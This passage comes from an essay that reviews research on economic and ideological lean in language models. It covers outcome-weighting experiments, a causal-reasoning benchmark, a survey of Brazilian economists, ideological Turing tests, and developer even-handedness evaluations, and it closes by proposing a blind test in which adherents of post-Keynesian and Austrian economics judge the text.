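In the central bank prompts, inflation had almost twice its usual weight but still less than unemployment. A decision that brought inflation down from 5% to 2% and moved unemployment from the lower forecast to the higher one would gain 12.9 points for inflation and lose 17.5 for unemployment, for a net loss of 4.6. Chupilkin also gave the stimulus prompts to four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest weight in all four, from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

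Chupilkin concludes that the models have "what some may call a left of center orientation", because jobs, equality and the environment counted for more than growth, inflation and debt. That is a reasonable reading of the table, but the ranking depends on how far apart the forecasts for each outcome were. The two inflation forecasts were 3 points apart, and each point of inflation lowered approval by about 2.4 points. The growth forecasts were 1.5 points apart, and each point of growth raised approval by a similar amount, about 2.0 points. The inequality forecasts were 4 points apart on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 100 and usually moves slowly. If they had been 1 point apart, with the same effect per point, inequality would have had a weight of 3.6, about half that of inflation.

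In the revised version of *Left Leaning Models*, from December 2025, high growth is among the models' strongest preferences, together with low unemployment and low inequality. In the first version, growth mattered least. One possible reason is that even "lower" growth in the first version was an improvement on the baseline. The revision also reports that models show loss aversion, meaning that they react more strongly to losses than to gains, so they would give little weight to an outcome that only ever improves. Inflation and debt remain low priorities in the revision. Since a preference for growth fits either side of politics, the case for a left lean now depends mainly on those low priorities and on the weight models give to inequality.

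No economists took the test in the first version, so it doesn't show that the models were to the left of the profession. To find out, someone would have to give the same 640 prompts to central bankers or finance ministry staff.

The bigger limitation for studying schools of thought is that the prompts supplied the forecasts, which removed most of what the schools argue about. A post-Keynesian and a New Keynesian might agree that unemployment is worse than inflation and still disagree about raising interest rates, because they expect it to have different effects.

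MMT economists see no financial limit on public spending, so if they had separate forecasts for inflation and unemployment, they would presumably care little whether debt reached 90% of GDP. GPT-4o mini deducted 9 points for debt at that level, and the larger GPT-4o deducted almost 18 in the stimulus prompts. These models lean left by Chupilkin's measure, but they disagreed with MMT, a mostly left-wing heterodox school, on the subject it is best known for.

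### Which mistakes models make

A model that prefers low unemployment may still describe the effects of a policy accurately. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested this with EconCausal, a benchmark of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each item describes a setting, a cause (such as a minimum wage increase) and an outcome (such as employment). The model must predict whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect.

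To find items on which supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results, Lee and colleagues asked four language models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, to state both sides' expectations without seeing the study's result, and took majority votes. The two sides differed on 1,056 items. Of these, the published result matched the interventionist expectation on 507 and the pro-market one on 371.

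Two economics professors then checked a sample of 126 items and accepted 94% and 98% of the models' classifications, so gross errors in the labels are unlikely. But the professors saw each classification and only had to approve or reject it, which makes agreement easier than if they had labelled the items themselves.

Lee and colleagues use two measures. The accuracy gap compares how often a model is right when the evidence favours each side:

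$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{intervention}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{market}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{intervention}}$ is the percentage of correct answers on the 507 items with an interventionist result, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{market}}$ is the percentage on the 371 items with a pro-market result. The error-direction score looks only at the wrong answers:

$$\text{error direction} = 100\times\frac{E_{\text{intervention}} - E_{\text{market}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

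$E_{\text{intervention}}$ is the number of wrong answers that match the interventionist expectation, $E_{\text{market}}$ is the number that match the pro-market one, and $E_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of wrong answers. If a model gave 200 wrong answers, 110 leaning towards intervention and 90 towards the market, it would score +10.

Of the 20 models, 13 were closed, which means people can use them only through a company's service, and seven were open, which means anyone can download them. The table gives the averages and some individual results.

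| Model | Right on interventionist results | Right on pro-market results | Accuracy gap | Error direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
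| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the evidence favoured intervention. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and, narrowly, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the most accurate model on the contested items. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a large positive gap, so the reversal does not hold for all Anthropic models. Newer models generally had smaller gaps, and the models people use today may have none. The gap also varied by subject, averaging 20.2 points in health and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade.

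Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of why models do worse on items with pro-market results. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of every item from 1 to 5, then paired 352 items from each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5, and the same 17 models still had a positive gap. A regression on all 878 items also allowed for the direction of each published result, in case models tend to answer "increase", and the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher on interventionist results. GPT-5-mini has a gap of 9.7 points itself, so it is not an ideal judge of difficulty.

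A better explanation for the accuracy gap is that the interventionist side is right more often in this set, 57.7% of the time. Suppose a model had no information about an item except this rate, and guessed the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time. It would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist results and 42.3% of the pro-market ones, a gap of 15.4 points. It would also make about 214 errors in each direction, so its error-direction score would be zero. A model can therefore have a large accuracy gap without being more interventionist than the published evidence.

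The closed models look somewhat like a better-informed version of this guesser. GPT-5.2 got about 130 of the interventionist results wrong and about 133 of the pro-market ones, so its error score is close to zero despite a gap of 10 points. Across all 20 models, 59.5% of the answers that matched one side's expectation matched the interventionist side's, barely more than the share among the published results. Pairing equal numbers of items doesn't remove this problem, because it changes the selection of items but not the models' answers. The open models' errors lean further towards intervention than the guesser's would, so these models probably have some lean of their own.

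Whether the closed models' pattern should be called bias therefore depends partly on the published research. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that economists may be more likely to study or publish cases in which intervention works, and a model that matches the published record would then reflect that selection. Either way, a finance ministry that asks one of these models about a policy that backfired elsewhere is less likely to get the right answer than if the policy had worked.

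Examples in the prompt did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues showed the models one related finding before each question, sometimes with an interventionist result and sometimes with a pro-market one. If examples steered the models, an interventionist example should have raised accuracy where the interventionist side was right and lowered it where the market side was right. For closed models, accuracy with an interventionist example was 4.0 points higher than with a pro-market one where the interventionist side was right, as expected, but it was also 0.4 points higher where the market side was right. For open models the differences were +1.8 and −1.8, which weakly fits the expected pattern. Across individual models, the difference on pro-market results ranged from −18 to +12 points. Each condition had fewer than 160 items, and the two kinds of example went with partly different items, so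 much of that variation is probably noise.

Instruction tuning had a clearer effect. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after it and found that both became more accurate overall, but improved more on one side. The gap grew from 9.9 points to 20.3 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 11.5 to 16.4 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The lean was present before tuning, as it was in the model that Ceron and colleagues studied.

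These results provide little evidence about schools of thought, because the benchmark would treat one of the central disputes between them as uncontested. Its labelling instructions gave a rise in the oil price leading to inflation as an example on which both ideologies agree. The left and right may agree on this, but neither the Mises Institute nor Hein accepts that a higher oil price is enough by itself to cause lasting inflation.

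The correct answers also come from leading journals, which are where mainstream economics appears by Dequech's definition. A model that reproduced these answers perfectly would show no gap and no errors in either direction, but it would have learned mainstream empirical economics.

### What Brazilian economists saw in ChatGPT's answers

Iazdi tested whether ChatGPT leans towards orthodox or heterodox economics, which the other two studies did not. Iazdi expected an orthodox bias, reasoning that orthodoxy makes up a large part of the mainstream and so probably of the training text. On 3 April 2023, Iazdi asked ChatGPT about the Brazilian central bank's interest rate, Brazilian taxes and how to reduce inequality, then lightly edited the replies into three statements. Economics professors and graduate students in Brazil, who did not know who had written the statements, rated them from 0 (extremely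 orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox), with 5 meaning neither.

The final sample had 83 people, most of whom put their own views at 8, 9 or 10. To check that they understood the scale in roughly the same way, Iazdi included two statements assembled from politicians' remarks. Participants could evidently recognise orthodox economics, since they gave an average of 1.2 to the statement from Paulo Guedes, a former economy minister whom Iazdi took to be orthodox, and 6.4 to the one from Fernando Haddad, the finance minister at the time.

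In Iazdi's working paper, ChatGPT's statements averaged 3.60 on interest rates, 4.94 on taxes and 5.72 on inequality. The overall average of 4.76 did not support the hypothesis of an orthodox bias, and Iazdi judged ChatGPT to be fairly impartial.

The mostly heterodox sample is less of a problem than one might expect. Iazdi estimated that each step towards heterodoxy in a participant's own views raised the average rating by 0.17. By that estimate, participants in the exact middle of the scale would have given ChatGPT about 4.7, still close to neutral. (The estimate comes from the 67 participants who distinguished the two politicians most clearly, and who gave ChatGPT an average of 5.02.)

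A rating near 5 is harder to interpret. The tax statement said that lower taxes can encourage growth, that higher taxes can pay for public services, and that a government would need to weigh the costs and benefits carefully. Few economists would object to that, but none would recognise it as the view of their own school. The inequality statement made actual proposals, combining higher taxes on large incomes, dividends and property with education, microcredit and support for entrepreneurs. Participants may have found some of these orthodox and others heterodox. Both statements received ratings near the middle, but neither explained what any school thinks.

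Participants rated ChatGPT's statement on interest rates furthest from the middle, although it made no recommendation. ChatGPT wrote that the central bank could cut rates if the economy slowed and raise them if it overheated, depending on circumstances. Participants still placed the statement clearly on the orthodox side, presumably because it rests on the assumption that a central bank should manage demand and inflation through interest rates. Hein and the Mises Institute both reject that assumption, for opposite reasons. So an answer can be neutral about what to do and still exclude several schools through its account of how the economy works. This is hard to see in the average across the three topics, because the slightly heterodox rating on inequality offsets part of the orthodox one on interest rates.

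The scale from orthodox to heterodox is also hard to apply to schools of thought. Iazdi let participants explain how they understood the two terms, and some associated orthodoxy with trust in markets and heterodoxy with a larger role for the state. Someone using those definitions might rate an Austrian proposal to abolish the central bank as extremely orthodox, although the Austrian school is heterodox. One participant wrote that the terms make sense for methods but are of limited use for classifying policies.

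The survey is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT's answers to Iazdi put Brazil's main interest rate in 2022 at around 6.5%, when it had climbed to 13.75%, an error that would be surprising from a current model. Later Brazilian research has addressed other questions. *Language models and political bias* compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok with Brazilian public opinion, using 22 political questions and a 2022 national election survey. Each model was given the questions 50 times, which is a better check on chance variation than Iazdi's two attempts, but agreement with voters does not show whether economic advice is orthodox. A proper replication would put Iazdi's questions to current models, recruit more orthodox economists, and replace the single scale with a separate rating for each school.

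### How the results fit together

Suppose all three studies had tested the same model on the minimum wage. In Chupilkin's experiment, it reads a forecast that an increase will reduce inequality, and approves, which counts as leaning left. In the test by Lee and colleagues, it reads about a city where an increase reduced employment and predicts this correctly, which improves its record on pro-market results. In Iazdi's study, it writes that the effects depend on the size of the increase and the local labour market, and economists give the answer a 5. These responses are consistent with one another, since people also often want a policy to work, admit that it did not in a particular place, and describe the debate politely.

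*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a model always mentions arguments from both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever someone makes it choose. Iazdi's participants might well have found this model's essays balanced, but Chupilkin's prompts, which allowed only a number as an answer, would have exposed its preference immediately.

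The studies also use different standards of neutrality. Chupilkin compares the weight of some goals with the weight of others. Lee and colleagues compare models with published findings, and Iazdi compares them with what Brazilian economists consider the middle, in a country where heterodox economics has a secure place in the profession. A model could match the published findings exactly and still seem orthodox in Campinas. (Researchers who give a model matching left-wing and right-wing requests, to see whether it treats them equally, use yet another standard.)

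Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were in both Chupilkin's experiment and that of Lee and colleagues, and their results agree. Both models gave unemployment and inequality more weight than inflation, and both had large accuracy gaps in favour of intervention (13.6 and 17.2 points). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slight accuracy gap in favour of the market and was also among the models whose votes tilted towards freshwater economists. A claim that "AI leans left on economics" should therefore specify at least the model and the test.

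Chupilkin's weights would be most relevant to a minister who wanted a model to choose a policy, because they show which goals the model would sacrifice for others. The errors that Lee and colleagues counted matter more if the minister wants to predict a policy's effects. Their study also has the firmest standard of comparison, and it suggests that the lean is modest in closed models and shrinking.

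### Changing sides without adding a school

None of the three studies measured how often models mention minority schools, and a model can lean left, lean right or show no lean without ever mentioning one. Suppose 100 finance ministers ask a model how to get out of a recession. It tells 80 of them to spend more on public works and unemployment benefits, and the other 20 to cut company taxes and make hiring and firing easier. A test would find that the model leans left. Retraining it to give each answer 50 times would remove the lean, and retraining it too far would make it lean right.

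None of the 100 ministers would learn what an Austrian or a Marxian thinks. Austrians argue that cheap credit led firms into unprofitable investments, which the recession has to clear away. Public works would delay this, as would tax cuts meant to keep those firms in business. Marxians such as Roberts blame falling profitability, which they argue returns under left-wing and right-wing governments alike. Both schools reject the assumption, shared by the left-wing and right-wing answers, that well-chosen policies can bring a basically sound economy out of recession.

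The developer could also do the opposite and leave the lean unchanged. If the model added an accurate paragraph on each of these two theories to all 100 answers, it would still recommend public works 80 times and so still lean left, but every minister would know that the theories exist and why people hold them.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark could be adapted to test what models know about schools of economic thought. Adherents of each school, rather than language models, would state what it expects on each item, and the effect of oil prices on inflation would then count as contested. The test would need to cover more than the direction of an effect, because an Austrian and a mainstream free-market economist would both expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment.

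## Ideological Turing tests of people and of models

A model could predict the effect of every policy in Lee and colleagues' benchmark and still be unable to argue the way an Austrian economist would. An ideological Turing test can check this by showing the model's arguments to Austrian economists. In such a test, someone states a view they don't hold, and passes if people who do hold it can't tell the statement from a real adherent's. The name alludes to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. People do well on these tests about subjects like party politics, at least when they only have to write a paragraph. There is much less evidence about models, partly because the companies that build them have used other models as judges.

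### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

The test came out of an argument about economists. Paul Krugman, a prominent Keynesian, told an interviewer that a liberal or a saltwater economist could explain what the other side thinks, whereas someone "fiercely anti-Keynesian" could not get a Keynesian argument even "remotely right". Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied in June 2011 on the economics website Econlib. He doubted that Krugman's side was better at this but liked the standard. He thought people show that they are objective when they can state an opposing position as clearly and persuasively as its supporters. He also thought a position is less likely to be true if people who can explain it correctly still reject it.

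Caplan proposed settling the matter in a chat room, where he would join five randomly chosen liberals with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Random guessing would identify the impostor one time in six. Caplan offered to bet that he would do better than Krugman, provided the comparison was between people in the same field.

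Caplan's reason for expecting to win also applies to minority schools. He said nobody could get an economics PhD from Princeton without learning Keynesian macroeconomics, but it was easy to get one without learning what libertarians believe. By his account, Krugman had to learn in his spare time the libertarian views that his training left out. Post-Keynesians and Austrians could make the same argument about New Keynesians, and Solow's admission that he had never tried very hard to find a positive doctrine in post-Keynesian economics supports them. If they are right, a panel of mainstream economists would be poorly qualified to judge whether a model has stated a heterodox view correctly.

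In a comment on the post, Peter Jackson added that someone can repeat an argument without understanding it, because understanding means accepting the opponent's premises for the sake of the argument. He complained that people, mostly on the left, restate an opponent's argument, quietly replace its premises with their own and then mock the result. A model makes the same substitution when it writes an Austrian analysis that assumes an inflation target.

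### Smith's objection

The economist Noah Smith argued on the blog Noahpinion in 2014 that people could pass the test without understanding anything, using Austrian economics as the example. Smith imagined a judge asking why we must accept the axiom that humans act, the starting point of Mises's system, and copied an answer from the Mises Institute's website, roughly that denying the axiom is itself an action and so refutes itself. Smith had no idea what this meant, but thought an Austrian judge might well prefer a reworded version of it to the answer of a real Austrian who had studied the website less carefully.

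Smith argued that an ideology, unlike intelligence, has a limited stock of questions and answers, so a person with a good memory can learn them all. Smith compared this to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese gives correct replies in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. Smith also raised the practical objections that participants would have to be anonymous and that someone other than the test-taker would have to certify the real adherents. In ordinary debates, Smith added, people mention the test mainly to make an opponent accept their terminology and premises before the argument starts.

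The memory objection looks even stronger for language models, which have probably processed more of the Mises Institute's website than most Austrian economists have read. But a model can give a minister an accurate account of the Austrian case, if that is what the minister asks for, even without understanding the school deeply. Memorisation becomes a problem when the minister describes a situation that no Austrian economist has written about. The model then has nothing to copy and may use the economics it has seen most often instead.

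Readers of Smith's post disagreed about how serious the objection was. Some thought that anyone who can explain an idea and apply it well enough does understand it. One said that students can also pass exams by reciting answers, yet nobody concludes that exams are useless. Another said that mathematics professors deal with this problem by changing a familiar question enough that only a student with some insight can answer it. The last reply is the most useful for testing models because it suggests giving them new cases and follow-up questions.

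Even good questions may not distinguish well-informed outsiders from adherents. One reader pointed to yearly contests between Catholics and atheists run by the writer Leah Libresco. In this reader's view, judges could identify only the weaker contestants by their factual knowledge. When everyone knew the facts, judges had to rely on emotion, emphasis and style, which helped only a little.

### How well people do

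Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a large version of the test on US partisans in 2019 and described it in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online, assigned each a party at random, and asked for at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to it. About half of the writers were therefore pretending. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then read 16 statements each and earned up to $4 for correctly guessing which were real.

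Readers did no better than chance, even on statements that claimed to come from their own party. The researchers measured this with a statistic from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

In $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, $H$ is the share of real statements that readers call real, $F$ is the share of fake statements they call real, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If readers accept 60% of both kinds, $d'$ is zero. If they accept 80% of the real statements and 50% of the fake ones, it is 0.84. For both parties, $d'$ was close to zero, largely because readers believed too many statements. Committed partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

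This could mean that Democrats and Republicans understand each other well, or that the test was too easy. A statistical program could tell the real and fake statements apart about 70% of the time, and a second program, which used a small language model, did better, so the statements did differ in ways that readers missed. When the researchers gave ChatGPT 48 of the statements in May 2024, it was even more likely than people to label them genuine, which is a reason for caution about using models as judges.

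A 100-word paragraph also gives pretenders few chances to make a mistake. Someone could write this short Austrian statement after reading a single web page: "I'm an Austrian because central banks push interest rates too low, which causes booms that end in busts, and because no official can know the right price of money." It consists of slogans and doesn't show whether the writer would recommend a 2% inflation target two questions later. The researchers suggested that pretenders might fail if they had to write 1,000 words or answer questions, though real adherents might also start to look suspicious.

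Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested British people on veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, and asked each person for three arguments that their own side might give and three that the other side might give. A separate group of 1,200 people then rated the arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). (The abstract gives 1,200 as the total, but the method description makes clear that the raters were additional.) Ten people from each side rated each argument.

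Brand and colleagues used two pass marks. An argument met the absolute mark if a person who held the position rated it 6 or 7. The relative mark was the average rating that people who held the position gave to their own side's arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writers | Position they imitated | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 32% | 71% |
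| Non-vegans | For veganism | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid vaccines | For vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid vaccines | Against vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters | Against Brexit | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit opponents | For Brexit | 44% | 66% |

The top row shows how much the pass mark matters. Non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments only 4.49 on average. Rounding this set the relative pass mark at 4, so vegans could pass with arguments that non-vegans rated "neither agree nor disagree". Under the absolute standard, vegans passed less than half as often.

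Brand and colleagues had thought that minorities such as vegans might do better because they hear the majority's arguments all the time, but they found no evidence of this. People who said they read about the topic more, or discussed it more with opponents, were not more likely to pass either. These results count against a general minority advantage, but they hardly test Caplan's claim about economists, because vegans, unlike economists with minority views, don't have to pass exams on the majority's position.

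A bigger difference from Caplan's proposal is that the raters never tried to spot impostors. They only rated how much they agreed with each argument, and people can agree with a weak version of their own view. A post-Keynesian would probably agree that disputes over wages and profits can add to inflation, so this diluted version of Hein's theory could easily pass. Brand and colleagues also removed sarcasm and insults from the arguments and put them all in the first person. This made the comparison fairer, but it may also have helped some impostors pass.

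The Experimental History post mentions research by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the US health insurance law. Obamacare is closer to economic policy than veganism is, so the high pass rates in other tests may be a poor guide to how well economists would imitate each other.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, which would mean stating each side's position in terms that its supporters would accept as their own (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). The evaluation in that post measures something else. OpenAI described a similar evaluation a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

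| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 prompts on 100 topics |
| Variation | Two requests from opposing political perspectives | Five wordings, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Main faults | One side gets less depth, engagement or evidence | Stating personal opinions, covering one side more, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, refusing without good reason |
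| Type of answer | Mostly requested | Mostly default |

Anthropic tests models with pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt is to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and the other is to argue for the Republican one. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, its score falls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison between companies is rough, because some models ran with their developers' usual standing instructions and others ran without them.

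Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, scores Mythos 5.1 at 98.3% on the same 1,350 pairs, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, both without standing instructions. The gain came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, says in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5 and two smaller models in October. The site also tried 36 pairs of its own on the two smaller models, and an outside model judged them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs.

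OpenAI scored GPT-5 and older models for political bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, especially those with a liberal slant. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT answers and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed signs of political bias. The share was this low partly because few of the questions had a political slant.

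These evaluations help show whether a model favours Democrats or Republicans. A model could score perfectly on Anthropic's and still flatten every school in the inflation table, because the judge compares the two answers with each other and not with what adherents believe. Suppose a pair of prompts asked for the post-Keynesian and the Austrian case on 8% inflation. The model writes three paragraphs for each, equally fluent and with equally good evidence, but both essays assume that the central bank should steer demand until inflation returns to 2%. The essays are even-handed, but neither school would accept its essay as an account of its views.

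The choice of sides is another limitation. Anthropic concentrated on current US political debate, and OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from prominent cultural issues. Such a test includes a heterodox school's position only if one of the parties has adopted it. The five schools in the inflation table form ten possible pairs, and a left-right pair may not match any of them.

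OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage could in principle catch omissions, because it penalises answers that leave out a perspective where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But the judge, GPT-5, has to identify which viewpoints exist and decide which are legitimate. If it treats inflation as a debate between two parties, it will not penalise an answer for leaving out the post-Keynesians.

Using a model as the judge makes this problem worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness ratings, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic takes the models' consistency as a sign of reliability. It is some evidence that the result does not depend on which model is the judge, but Gürdal and Torul found that models' answers about economics agree much more than economists' do. If two judges had both learned the same caricature of MMT, they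 would agree that a model repeating it had described MMT well.

The judges sometimes disagreed about what balance means. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude marked such pairs down. GPT-5's standard would let a model avoid making the harder side's argument. In 2025, disagreements like these affected a larger share of ratings than the one or two percentage points that now separate the newest Claude models from a perfect score, so further gains on this test would be hard to interpret.

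Anthropic also measures how often models acknowledge opposing views, for example with sentences that begin with "however" or "although". Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. This can help a reader who wants both sides, but it makes an ideological Turing test harder to pass. An Austrian economist writing against central banking would rarely add that most economists disagree, so a judge could easily identify a model that does. Someone who asks for the Austrian case might be best served by a faithful statement of it, followed by a separate note on how many economists accept it.

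People use Claude to learn about policy. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues, and that only about 0.01% include a request for advice on how to vote. The figures come from 250,000 conversations over one week. If they are typical, a model has far more chances to misstate a position than to recommend a candidate.

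### Models that imitate a thinker, a party or a person

A few researchers have tested imitations on people who know the original. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Participants then had to find Dennett's answer among the five.

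Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his answers 51% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. So a model that is now several generations out of date could often fool specialists, but it did not pass, because they still identified Dennett's answers far more often than chance.

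The study is mainly of historical interest, and it concerns a single prolific philosopher, Daniel Dennett. A school is harder to imitate because its members disagree, so a model has to avoid combining positions that no single member holds together. It is also easier in one respect, because judges may attribute a slightly odd claim to a different current within the school, whereas with Dennett they could only conclude that the claim misrepresented him.

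In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers mistook a model's imitation of a particular person for the real person, but the person's acquaintances did not. The sample was tiny, so this is little more than an anecdote, but it fits the result for Dennett, where the people who knew least were the easiest to fool. A member of the public, or another model, may likewise be too unfamiliar with post-Keynesian economics to recognize an imitation of it.

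The persuasiveness of a model's messages doesn't show whether a school's supporters would recognise their own views in them. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested political messages that GPT-4 wrote, sometimes while playing a Democrat or a Republican. In an experiment with 4,955 people, these messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more so on some issues. Playing a partisan made no significant difference to persuasiveness overall. A message can change an outsider's mind without containing anything that a committed supporter would recognise, and a school's actual reasons may be the least persuasive part of its case.

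None of these tests showed adherents of a heterodox school a current model's account of that school without telling them who wrote it. Iazdi's survey came closest. The economists, most of them heterodox, rated ChatGPT's statements blind, but Iazdi did not ask ChatGPT to speak for a school or ask the economists whether a post-Keynesian could have written the statements.

### A blind test for two schools

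Post-Keynesian and Austrian economics would be good schools to start with. They are on opposite sides politically, so a model that fails on both probably has a problem with heterodox economics and not just with the left or the right. Both also have enough adherents to supply judges.

Judges should be economists who describe themselves as members of the school and have published work in its tradition, and someone outside the research team should check this. The panel needs to include judges from the school's different branches. For example, some Austrians want banks to hold full reserves against deposits, while others would let banks issue money freely and compete. Each judge would answer "Did an adherent of this school write this?" and mark any sentence that no adherent would write. Judges should know that the writers include adherents of branches different from their own, since otherwise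 they might reject everyone they disagree with.

They would read texts from four sources:

- real adherents who are not on the panel;
- the model, told to answer as an adherent, with its answers chosen at random and not for quality;
- mainstream economists who are paid more if they fool the judges;
- adherents who deliberately write a diluted version or one with mainstream premises.

The mainstream economists take Krugman's role in the original bet. If the model does better than they do, a minister who wants the Austrian view may be better off asking the model than the ministry's own economists, even if the model fails the test. The deliberately faulty texts check whether the judges can detect flattening. If Austrians accept those texts as readily as real Austrian ones, their acceptance of the model's texts is not evidence that the model avoids flattening.

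Style is the hardest thing to control. One person who tried a web version of the party test commented on the Experimental History post that they had recognised a real statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. Economists who have read a lot of chatbot prose could similarly identify the model by its style, without considering its economics. All writers should therefore have the same word limit, and an editor should remove obvious mannerisms and let the human writers confirm that the meaning has not changed.

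Editing won't remove every clue, so a group of mainstream economists should judge the same texts. If they can also spot the model, they are probably recognizing its style. If only the Austrians can, the problem is more likely its content. The table gives invented results for an Austrian test.

| Writer | Accepted by Austrian judges | Accepted by mainstream judges |
|---|---|---|
| Real Austrians | 72% | 70% |
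| Model | 55% | 69% |
| Mainstream economists pretending | 50% | 66% |
| Austrians writing faulty versions | 25% | 64% |

Here the Austrian judges can tell the model from real Austrians somewhat better than chance ($d'$ of about 0.46), while the mainstream judges are close to chance (about 0.03). The model still imitates Austrians slightly better than the mainstream economists who tried.

Each writer would first explain the school's answer to 8% inflation, the kind of question Smith's reciter could prepare for. The second task would be about an invented country with a combination of problems so unusual that no website has the Austrian answer to it. The country might, for example, have a currency tied to its neighbour's, wages that rise automatically with rents, and a single state-owned bank. Researchers could run the model both with and without web search, since many people use models that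 search, and check all the answers for copied passages.

Follow-up questions would then test the premises. Some should be the same for everyone, so that the results are comparable, and a second group of adherents should write the others after reading the first answers. The writers would reply in writing after a fixed delay, because a live chat would reveal how fast the model types. These are examples of fixed questions, with answers taken from the Mises Institute's and Hein's accounts of inflation:

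| School | Follow-up question | Reply from the school's premises | Reply from borrowed premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian | Productivity is rising and prices are falling by 1% a year. What should the central bank do? | Nothing, because this kind of deflation is harmless and fighting it creates excess money | Cut interest rates until inflation is back at 2% |
| Austrian | The price of oil doubles but there has been no credit expansion. Will there be general inflation? | No, oil becomes dearer relative to other goods | Yes, so the central bank should prevent it from spreading |
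| Post-Keynesian | Energy is cheap again. Is inflation over? | Only if firms and workers have stopped claiming more income than there is | Yes, once the output gap has closed |
| Post-Keynesian | Unemployment is very low. Is it time to raise interest rates? | No, agree on a norm for wage growth instead of fine-tuning with interest rates | Yes, gradually, alongside wage moderation |

Adherents should check these replies before the test, and some would want to change them. A model might also give an unexpected reply that follows from the school's premises, so the judges should make the final decision rather than simply follow the table.

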